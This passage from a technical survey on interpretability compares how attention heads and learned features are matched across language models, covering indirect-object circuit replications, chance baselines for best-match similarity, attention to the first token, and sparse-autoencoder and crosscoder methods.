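Ratios are unstable when the control is close to zero. OLMoE's name movers have a ratio of 34 and Pythia's S-inhibition heads have a ratio of 7.4, yet the Pythia heads are further from their control in standard deviations. Ten draws are also too few for a conventional significance test, because a random group would still have a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of beating all ten. The ten-draw comparison omits Pythia's 82-point loss, the largest effect on the indirect object task.

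### How far the two studies conflict

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm for the indirect object task tends to replicate, while Xu concludes that each model needs its own analysis. Both could be right, because Tigges and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family, while Xu compared models from different families. The two studies overlap in Pythia at about 1 billion parameters, where name movers and copy-suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the logits, but removing the heads Xu identified as name movers improves accuracy.

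Backup heads could explain much of this. Tigges and colleagues measured direct effects, while Xu measured total effects, which include the responses of later layers. GPT-2 small's name movers would look unimportant by Xu's method too, since removing them lowers the logit difference by only 5%. If the original name movers can fail Xu's test, the failure of Pythia's heads is weak evidence that Pythia has no name movers.

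The studies also chose different heads. Tigges and colleagues required name movers to copy names, but Xu required only that they attend to the recipient. In GPT-2 small, negative name movers also attend to the recipient. If Pythia 1B has such heads, Xu's set would include both heads that help the model predict the recipient's name and heads that make that prediction less likely.

The label "S-inhibition" is also used for different kinds of heads. Wang and colleagues used it for heads that stop the name movers from attending to the subject. Xu applied it to any head that attends strongly to the subject from the last position, which would include Pythia's helpful copy-suppression heads. The OLMo heads Xu describes lower the subject's own logit, which fits copy suppression better than the original meaning of S-inhibition.

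The previous-token result is harder to explain away. Previous-token heads help the induction heads detect the repeated name in the original circuit, so it is not surprising that removing them causes a large loss in Pythia. But removing Pythia's induction heads caused a loss of only 1 point. Either other heads take over from the induction heads, or the previous-token heads matter for another reason. Backups might explain why OLMo and OLMoE lose nothing without their previous-token heads, but the models would still differ in how much they depend on the removed heads.

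It is also unclear how Xu's models relate to the original circuit. Xu left out GPT-2 small because the model preferred the recipient on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found the same preference on 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%. Xu's prompts or scoring probably differ in some important way from those in the other two studies.

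The most useful next experiment would be to apply both methods to the same heads and prompts in all three models, and report the logit difference as well as accuracy. In Pythia 1B, one could remove Xu's name-mover heads while holding all later heads at their original outputs. If the logit difference falls sharply, these heads are name movers with backups; if it hardly changes, they are correlates, as Xu believes. In OLMo, path patching could show whether the heads that attend to the subject act through the name movers or directly on the logits. If they act through the name movers, OLMo shares this step of the algorithm with Pythia and GPT-2 small.

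The previous-token result needs a control with many more random draws, preferably hundreds. It also needs more than one training run per family, because Xu tested a single finished model from each. Since heads in Pythia-160M changed functions late in training, some of the differences between Xu's models could come from the training run rather than the model family.

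## Matching heads directly by correlation or similarity

An ablation signature depends on the tasks a researcher chooses. Pairwise matching avoids this choice. It has five steps:

1. Choose a quantity that means the same in both models, such as the attention from one token to another.
2. Run both models on the same text and record this quantity for every head.
3. Compute the similarity of each head in model A to each candidate head in model B.
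4. Pair the heads.
5. Compare the similarity of the pairs with what unrelated heads would score.

Most of the disagreement about results comes from the last two steps.

### Best match and one-to-one assignment

The two usual ways of pairing heads go back to work on image networks. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, then correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another copy. The best-match method, which the paper calls semi-matching, pairs each unit with the one it correlates with most, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one assignment gives each unit a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation.

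Here is an invented example with three heads in each model:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

If each of A's heads is matched to its most similar head in B, A1 and A2 both go to B1 and A3 goes to B2, for an average similarity of 0.85. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity pairs A2 with B3 instead, at 0.25, which lowers the average to 0.65. If a match requires a similarity of 0.8, all three of A's heads have a match by the first method but only two by the second.

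Best matches also depend on the direction of the search. Starting from model B, B1 goes to A1, B2 goes to A3, and B3's best match is also A3, at 0.30. All of A's heads have a counterpart in B, but only two of B's heads have one in A. Best matching from A to B suits the claim that model B has a counterpart for every head in model A. A claim that the two models have the same heads in the same numbers needs a one-to-one assignment, or at least best matches in both directions.

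Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for most units. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and another five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Many units had no good partner. The share without a match above 0.5 rose from 17% in the first layer to 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

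They also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of several units in the other network. About five units were enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and two or three in the second. Predictions were poor in deeper layers, for reasons they did not fully understand. The same method could match one head to two heads in another model that split its function. It would fail on the earlier made-up example of two models that divide induction differently, because no weighted sum of B's heads reproduces A1. Finding that match would require comparing whole groups of heads.

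### How taking the best match raises chance similarity

Unrelated heads rarely have a similarity of zero, and the best of several unrelated heads scores higher than a typical one. Suppose that chance similarities are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected best match then depends on the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Expected best similarity by chance |
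|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 8 (for example, one layer of a small model) | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 1,024 (32 layers of 32 heads) | 0.62 |

A best match of 0.55 would therefore be some evidence of a real counterpart with 8 candidates, but none with 100. Averaging the best matches over many pairs of models doesn't remove the bias, because each one is already too high. One-to-one assignment has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it also picks the best of many possible pairings.

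Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse this effect for whole layers, where researchers often report only the most similar pair. They show that with $M$ comparisons, the expected maximum under chance is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance similarity, $\sigma$ bounds its spread and $C$ is a constant. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they can seem more alike even if they are unrelated.

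Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its response to one text is compared with the other model's response to a different text. They do this many times, each time repeating the whole search, including the choice of the maximum. The calibrated score is zero if the real result does not exceed a high quantile of the shuffled results, and a perfect match still scores 1. After this correction, much of the previously reported convergence between models disappeared, but the models still agreed about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbors.

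*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and applies a single shuffle to all of a model's layers. Applying a single shuffle to all heads would likewise keep near-duplicate heads near-duplicates, as they are in the real search. Shuffling each head separately would make the candidates look more independent than they are and set the chance level too high.

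Shuffling prompts does not remove the match between the attention patterns of previous-token heads in two models, because these heads attend the same way on every prompt of a given length. The correction would therefore count a genuine match as chance. The method tests whether two heads respond alike to the content of a text, so positional heads need a different baseline.

Maiorca and colleagues compared the total attention that each token receives in different models, after removing the average effect of the token's relative position. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.02 when they compared each model with the consensus of the other models on a different document, so almost none of the agreement was due to attention patterns that apply to any text. This check was enough because their comparison involves no search for a best match.

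### The method for neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a complete procedure, though for neurons rather than heads. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer, and it produces one number per token. The researchers ran five models with the GPT-2 architecture, each trained from a different random seed, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four models and kept the highest correlation from each.

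For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons, and searched for the best match again. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, but no single mixture is special. A neuron's excess correlation is its best match among real neurons minus its best match among mixtures, averaged over the four models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

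Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in model $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. Since both terms are maxima over the same number of candidates, much of the inflation cancels.

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small, and they don't know why GPT-2 small differs. Each comparison used models with the same architecture and training data, so one would expect even fewer matches between model families.

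The result did not depend much on which seeds they compared. For an average neuron, the best match scored only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. They also found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the token at the start of a text. With best matching, all 105 can pass even if another model has only one such neuron, so the percentage measures how many neurons have a counterpart, not how many distinct functions the models share.

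### What changes for heads

A head's output at each token is a vector whose coordinates can't be compared directly between models. Attention patterns and direct contributions to the logits avoid this problem, as explained earlier. So does the length of the output vector, which shows how much the head writes at each token and doesn't change when the coordinates are rotated.

One can also measure how similar a head's outputs are at different tokens, which shows which tokens the head treats alike. These similarities can then be compared between heads with a measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't require the two models' vectors to share a basis or even have the same dimension. However, Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA's usual form grows with the ratio of the vectors' dimension $d$ to the number of samples $n$. For unrelated vectors with equal variance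 in every direction, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. Two heads with 64-dimensional outputs would score about 0.39 by chance on 100 samples but less than 0.01 on 10,000.

Comparing each token's $k$ nearest neighbors in the two models is less affected by dimension. With $n$ tokens, the expected fraction of neighbors shared by chance is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the dimension. For 10 neighbors and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.01.

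The neuron baseline also needs some adjustment. One could randomly mix the outputs of heads in a single layer and search among the mixtures. Mixing attention patterns is less satisfactory, because a mixture is usually more spread out than any one of its patterns, and that alone could make it score lower or higher than a real head.

### Attention patterns across repeated training runs

Bali and colleagues applied best matching to attention patterns. They take a head $i$ from one training run and flatten its pattern on a prompt into a single list of numbers. They then compute the cosine similarity with the flattened pattern of each head $j$ in the same layer of another run. They average over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, keep the best-matching head, and average the result over the other runs. With $N$ runs, the stability of head $i$ in run $m$ is

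$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \cos\left(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\right)$$

They did this for 26 configurations of GPT-like models, which differ in depth (2 to 12 layers), number of heads per layer, training algorithm, and whether they have feed-forward layers. Each of the 24 smaller configurations had 50 training runs, and the two with 12 layers had 5 each. The main prompt set was 100 short text openings.

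In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Nearly all the deeper configurations had a similar dip around the middle layers. When the researchers let a head match any head in any layer, the scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger number of candidates. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer or a nearby one.

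The paper reports no chance baseline, so it is unclear how far 0.70 is above the score for unrelated heads. The closest substitute is commonness, a head's average similarity to the heads in its own layer of the same model. Commonness, like stability, is high in early and late layers and low in the middle. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any head in that layer of another run is a good match. The perfect score in the first layer could therefore mean that each head recurs, or only that the heads in this layer are hard to tell apart.

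One could compare a head's best match score in another run with its best match score among the other heads in its own layer. If the first score is no higher than the second, the match is no evidence of a specific counterpart. The two searches have almost the same number of candidates (8 and 7), so taking the maximum inflates both scores about equally. This baseline also works for positional heads.

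Chance could explain part of another result. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues interpret as a sign that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. But short prompts also leave a head little choice. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second has only two options. Consider two unrelated heads that each put all their attention on one available token, chosen at random. They agree at position $i$ with probability $1/i$, so on $n$ tokens their expected cosine similarity is

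$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is 0.46 for 5 tokens and 0.09 for 50. Real heads don't attend at random, but scores for different prompt lengths need separate baselines.

The effect of the training algorithm is also hard to interpret. Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights more consistently during training, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable with almost no loss in performance. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. The researchers think that controlling the growth of weights makes training runs converge on more similar heads. But smaller query weights might also raise the similarity scores by producing smaller differences between attention scores, and so flatter patterns. Two completely flat patterns have a cosine similarity of 1, even if the heads differ in other ways.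 Measuring how spread out the patterns are in models trained with each algorithm would show how much this matters.

Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to the same result. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity. These measures have different chance levels, which they did not correct for, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence of how much more stable the residual stream is.

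Comparing layers of one model is more reliable, because the prompts and the number of candidates are the same. Middle-layer heads have less similar patterns across runs than early and late heads. It is unclear whether this is because their functions recur less often or because early and late heads resemble all the heads in their layer.

### Attention to the first token

Many heads rest on the first token, and this alone can make two patterns look alike. Suppose that at some position, one head's attention to three tokens is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another's is (0.9, 0, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is

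$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

The two heads attend to different tokens apart from the first, so their cosine similarity is 0 without the first token. Using correlation instead of cosine similarity hardly helps, because the correlation with the first token included is still 0.98.

More generally, if two heads each put a share $f$ of their attention on the first token and the rest on a single token that differs between them, their similarity is $f^2/(f^2 + (1-f)^2)$. This reaches 0.70, the middle-layer average of Bali and colleagues, when $f$ is about 0.60, so two heads could match that average with nothing in common except their attention to the first token. The formula Bali and colleagues use includes this attention, which probably accounts for some of the stability they measured.

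In some models, a head has little effect when it attends mainly to the first token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head in GPT-2 medium outputs a vector about 19 times shorter when it attends to the start-of-text token than to an average token. They also found neurons that control this effect, such as one in layer 4 that increases a layer 5 head's attention to the start token and so shortens the head's output.

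This suggests weighting each attention value by the length of the vector the head writes from that token. Feucht and colleagues and Maiorca and colleagues do this in different ways. If the first token counts for 1/19.4 as much as the others, the two rows above become (0.046, 0.1, 0) and (0.046, 0, 0.1), and their similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.18. The weighting also reduces the influence of positions where the head writes almost nothing.

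Deleting the first token and rescaling each row to sum to one is riskier. A row with 99.9% of its attention on the first token would then count as much as a row where the head is fully active, so tiny differences in an inactive head could determine its match. Leaving the remaining weights unscaled avoids this.

Attention to the first token is still somewhat useful because it shows when a head is inactive. Two heads that become active in the same situations have something in common even if they read different tokens. It seems best to report agreement on when heads are active separately from agreement on which tokens they read. In the made-up example with three induction heads per model, A1 and B1 had a similarity of 0.56 with inactivity included. Without it, the similarity is 0.33, because each head is active in three situations and they share one.

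### Using attention without matching heads

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built LEMON, a system that predicts from a language model's attention patterns whether the model is making something up. They wanted it to work on models it was not trained on, so they first checked whether heads with the same layer and head number behave alike in different models.

They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, they computed how strongly it attends to the prompt compared with the answer written so far:

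$$\frac{\text{average attention to prompt tokens}}{\text{average attention to prompt tokens} + \text{average attention to answer tokens}}$$

The word "Sunday" came from a false claim about a restaurant's opening hours that both models had made. For this word, the correlation across the 1,024 pairs of heads with the same coordinates was 0.04. For 104 such invented words, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

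Low correlations would be expected if the head numbers are arbitrary, so they do not show that the heads lack counterparts elsewhere. But shuffling heads within a layer doesn't change the layer's average, so some correlation would remain if the layers differed strongly on this feature and in the same way in both models. Even the layer number therefore seems to be a poor guide to this feature.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues then tried to match the heads. They paired layers by relative depth and, within each pair, chose the one-to-one assignment of heads that made their average values of the feature most similar. They trained a simple classifier on the matched features from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The table gives the average AUC, which is the percent chance that a monitor ranks an invented token above a correct one, so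 guessing scores 50.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt-attention feature, heads not matched | 51.5 |
| Prompt-attention feature, heads matched one to one | 57.1 |
| LEMON variant that depends on head coordinates | 58.7 |
| LEMON, mixing information between heads | 67.8 |
| LEMON, treating each head separately | 69.4 |

The two main versions of LEMON make predictions without matching heads. They apply the same operations to every head and then average over heads and layers, so renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change the prediction.

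One-to-one matching helped a little, but this form of it was weak because it used a single average per head, computed from only one answer for the test model. Its low score is therefore not good evidence against matching in general. The matched features also give much less information than LEMON's inputs. The variant that depends on head coordinates is a fairer comparison because it gets the same inputs as the main versions, and it scored about 10 points lower.

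LEMON also uses the probability that the model gave each token, but this explains only part of its success. Without the probabilities, the two main versions still scored 64.6 and 65.6. Attention patterns therefore contain some signs of error that carry over between models, even when the monitor has no information about which head is which. But LEMON does not identify matching heads, and its signal could come from the combined behavior of many heads rather than from individual heads that recur across models.

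## Matching the features found in attention outputs

The methods described so far all compare whole heads, which works badly if one head performs several unrelated functions or several heads perform one function together.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a head that performs more than one task and a feature that several heads produce together. In GPT-2 small, head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in a text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in layer 10. In a two-layer model, three heads contribute to a single feature indicating that the current sentence is a question starting with "Which". This feature mainly makes a question mark more likely.

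### A dictionary for a whole attention layer

An alternative is to compare the signals an attention layer writes, regardless of which heads write them. Kissane and colleagues extract these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list called a dictionary.

They apply it to the joined outputs of a layer's heads before the multiplication by $W_O$, a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small. The autoencoder approximates $\mathbf{z}$ as

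$$\mathbf{z} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{z})$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. A separate dictionary for each head would miss signals that several heads write together.

Because $\mathbf{z}$ consists of one block of numbers per head, each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ also splits into one slice per head. Kissane and colleagues credit head $k$ with the share

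$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s slice. They tested this on head 1.6 of the two-layer model, a known induction head. It had a share of at least 0.6 in 586 features, and 450 of these behaved like induction features on real text, each firing just before a particular token was due to repeat. Only 3 of 500 features with a share below 0.1 did so.

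These shares are less suitable for comparing models. Doubling a head's values and halving its part of $W_O$ leaves the model's behavior unchanged but doubles the head's slice. If the slices of two heads have lengths in the ratio 3 to 4, the first head's share is 3/7, or 0.43. After its slice doubles, its share is 6/10, which meets the 0.6 cut-off. Multiplying each slice by its head's part of $W_O$ before measuring its length would avoid this.

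A second way to attribute a feature to heads uses its activations. Before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, a feature's activation is a sum with one term per head, so the terms show which head contributes most on each token. For a feature that predicts "board" by induction, head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variation. Splitting the sum by earlier token also shows which tokens the heads drew information from.

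Kissane and colleagues trained such dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2 small, one layer of the two-layer model and one layer of Gemma-2B. In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active on an average token, and they could interpret about 80% of a sample of 30 features per layer. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, measured relative to zero ablation. Zero ablation can be unusually harmful, so these percentages may overstate the quality of the reconstructions.

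### How many heads do several jobs

To estimate how common multi-purpose heads are, Kissane and colleagues listed the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. One of them then judged whether each head's ten features belonged together.

| Judgment | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
| All but one or two related | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Several jobs | 118 |

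They conclude that at least 90% of the heads do more than one job, counting every head outside the first row. They say the share could be higher, because a head whose top features are related may still do other jobs that show up further down the list.

The percentage is a lower bound only if one accepts the annotator's definition of a job. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and promote related words. The annotator counted this as several jobs because some of the topics are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one could also call it a single job, tracking context. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, though the test of head 10.2 shows that at least some heads do unrelated things.

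### Two induction heads that are not duplicates

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which seems redundant, but the features of head 5.1 suggested that the two heads differ. Many of these features fired only when at least the last two tokens repeated an earlier sequence, as in "A B C … A B", where C comes next.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without the dictionary. On random text with a single repeated token, head 5.1 had a prefix-matching score below 0.3, and head 5.5 scored about 0.7. With longer repeats, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7. They then changed an earlier token in real examples of long repeats so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

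The standard prefix-matching test can't separate these heads. When 50 random tokens appear twice, the match is at least two tokens long at 49 of the 50 positions in the second copy, so a head that needs a long match will score well. Kissane and colleagues also note that earlier work on a two-layer model found long-prefix induction in both heads it examined. Models may therefore share the two kinds of induction but divide them differently among their heads.

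Features can also show what one head passes to another. In the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, the induction heads send the S-inhibition heads a signal about the position of the repeated name. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the signal records whether the name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the name's position relative to "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%. Checking whether S-inhibition heads in two models use this signal could distinguish them more finely than checking whether both reduce attention to the repeated name.

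### Matching features between models

Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token. Researchers can therefore match features across models as Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons, by pairing each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlate most with its own on the same text. As with neurons, they need a cut-off for the correlation and a baseline to compare it with.

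Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information in a state that it updates at each token. Their dictionaries decompose the residual stream after each layer, not attention outputs. Over a million tokens, Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best match in Mamba, and more than 30% had a match above 0.95. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the models.

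The closest matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features in a pair responded to the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples. A strict correlation cut-off therefore favors simple features.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also examined how Mamba performs induction. When A B occurs in a text, a transformer's previous-token head records A at the position of B. Mamba instead combines A and B through a short convolution, an operation on a few neighboring tokens, and stores the result one position after B. The researchers consider this the same algorithm, although they compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity. If they are right, the same induction algorithm can occur in a model without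 induction heads.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also used the residual stream, but asked whether features have similar relations to each other in different models. They paired features by correlation, then removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and pairs where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They measured how well the two sets of feature directions line up after a linear transformation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, against 0.009 when they paired the same features at random.

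Lan and colleagues call the features "weakly universal". The baseline shows that the pairing reflects a real correspondence between features, but it covers only the pairs that passed the filters. The 20% also doesn't measure the share of features the models have in common, since some filters remove genuine matches.

Rare features can also produce false matches. The Pythia comparison used 30,000 tokens and dictionaries of 32,768 features. Suppose a feature in one model fires on a single token, and 3,000 features in the other model each fire once, at random. The chance that at least one of them fires on the same token is almost 10%, and the correlation would then be 1. The pair would also share a top token, so that filter wouldn't remove it. Requiring a minimum number of activations, or using much more text, would help.

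### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The main objection to feature matching is that training an autoencoder twice may not produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of the same feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Both autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the feature and between the directions that write it.

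Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary appeared in none of the others. Unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had clear meanings. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match had a similarity of 0.10.

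Two models with identical activations could therefore seem to share fewer than half of their features. A failed match may only mean that one dictionary lacks the feature or splits it differently.

The size of the problem depends on the autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, were less stable than an older kind that penalizes total activation. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older kind with smaller dictionaries and found over 90% of features shared. Their own tests covered feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, so their percentages may not apply to attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) identifies a separate challenge for dictionaries trained on attention outputs, which are concentrated in relatively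 few dimensions.

One reply is to measure this instability and use it as the baseline. Wang, Ge and colleagues did so before the objection had figures attached to it:

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, dictionary with another seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is present even when the model is the same. Retraining the model lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. That last figure may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features. The effect also varies between features. For 10% of them, the correlation with Mamba was more than 0.14 higher or more than 0.22 lower than the correlation with the other Pythia.

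The average of 0.81 and the shared fraction of 42% are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Wang, Ge and colleagues used the more stable kind of autoencoder, compared activations, and paired each feature with its best match in any layer. Paulo and Belrose compared directions within one layer and required a one-to-one match. Two features can also fire on mostly the same tokens when their directions have a similarity below 0.7. The baseline is therefore useful only if it uses the same dictionary type, similarity measure and matching rule as the comparison between models.

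One could also train several dictionaries per model and match only the features that recur in most of them. If a feature recurs in every dictionary of model A but in none of model B's, the random seed is unlikely to explain the difference. However, this method discards rare features, which Paulo and Belrose found were the least likely to recur.

### One dictionary for several models

Another reply is to train a single dictionary on both models, which avoids matching altogether. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this a crosscoder. It reads the activations of both models on the same text, computes one set of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds each model's activations from it:

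$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{m} W_{\text{enc}}^{m}\,\mathbf{a}^{m}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{m} = W_{\text{dec}}^{m} f + \mathbf{b}^{m}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^m$ is the activation vector of model $m$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has a separate writing direction in each model. A feature counts as shared if both directions are long. If the length of one is close to zero, the feature belongs to the other model.

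Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. The features fell into three clear groups, with one shared by both versions and the other two each specific to one version. Each version-specific group had between four and five thousand features. For a few thousand of the shared features, the directions in the two versions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that the model uses these concepts differently after fine-tuning, and they stress that the results are preliminary.

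A crosscoder may mislabel features as model-specific or shared. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific features tend to fire often and mix several meanings, so they may not reflect real differences between the models. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders that span the layers of one model. Each feature's writing directions were about equally strong across layers, but on average only one or two layers drove its activation. If the same happens between models, a feature could look shared when only one model activates it. Blanking out each model's input to the crosscoder in turn would test for this.

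More recent work compares less closely related models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations aligned across their different tokenizers. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compare a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and report fewer unique features in the mixture-of-experts model. The researchers designate some features as shared in advance, so the number of shared features depends partly on their choice.

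A joint dictionary can bias the comparison by making models look alike. In a crosscoder, both models have the same feature activations by design, so a correlation between them would be meaningless. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) address this in *SharedSAE* by giving each model its own encoder. They trained one residual-stream dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They selected the active features by a vote across the models for half of the training, and from one model alone for the other half. In the test, they selected features separately for each model, and activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as with separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The shared dictionary still explained 96.6% as much of the variance as the separate ones.

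An earlier method had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the models selected features jointly, but lower ones when each model selected them separately. Even with separate selection, some of SharedSAE's advantage must come from training, which rewards it for reconstructing each model's activations from another model's features. Ognev and colleagues claim only that one can learn a shared dictionary for these models, not that separate dictionaries would have contained the same features. Their results do show that separate dictionaries can miss much of what models have in common.

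### Decomposing attention itself

Four studies (Wang, Ge and colleagues; Lan and colleagues; Lindsey and colleagues; Ognev and colleagues) matched features in the residual stream. Every earlier layer contributes to that stream, so a match there can't be attributed to particular heads. Attention-output dictionaries solve this problem, but they describe only what a layer writes, not what determines where its heads attend.

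In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each small head writes along a single direction, so it can't write several unrelated signals. They report finer and cleaner versions of induction heads, successor heads and heads that attend mostly to the first token.

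Units like these would suit cross-model matching, because a criterion could require two units to agree on both where they attend and when they write. But they belong to the replacement layer, so one would still have to trace each unit back to the original heads. They also come from training a dictionary, so they would need Paulo and Belrose's seed test too.

### From matched features back to heads

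To turn a feature match into a claim about heads, one could train attention-output dictionaries for both models, match the features by activation, and compute each head's share of each matched feature. For head $k$ in model A and head $l$ in model B, add up the products of their shares over all matched pairs $(i, j)$:

$$C_{k,l} = \sum_{(i,j)} h^{A}_{i,k}\, h^{B}_{j,l}$$

The entries of the table $C$ sum to the number of matched features, and how those features are spread across the table shows whether individual heads correspond.

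In the made-up models from the beginning, model A divides induction by distance and model B by kind of token. If each of the nine situations has its own feature, written entirely by the one active head, then all nine features match. Every entry in the table is 1, because each head in A shares exactly one feature with each head in B. If the heads corresponded one to one, the table would have three entries of 3 and six of 0. The method therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same number of induction heads.

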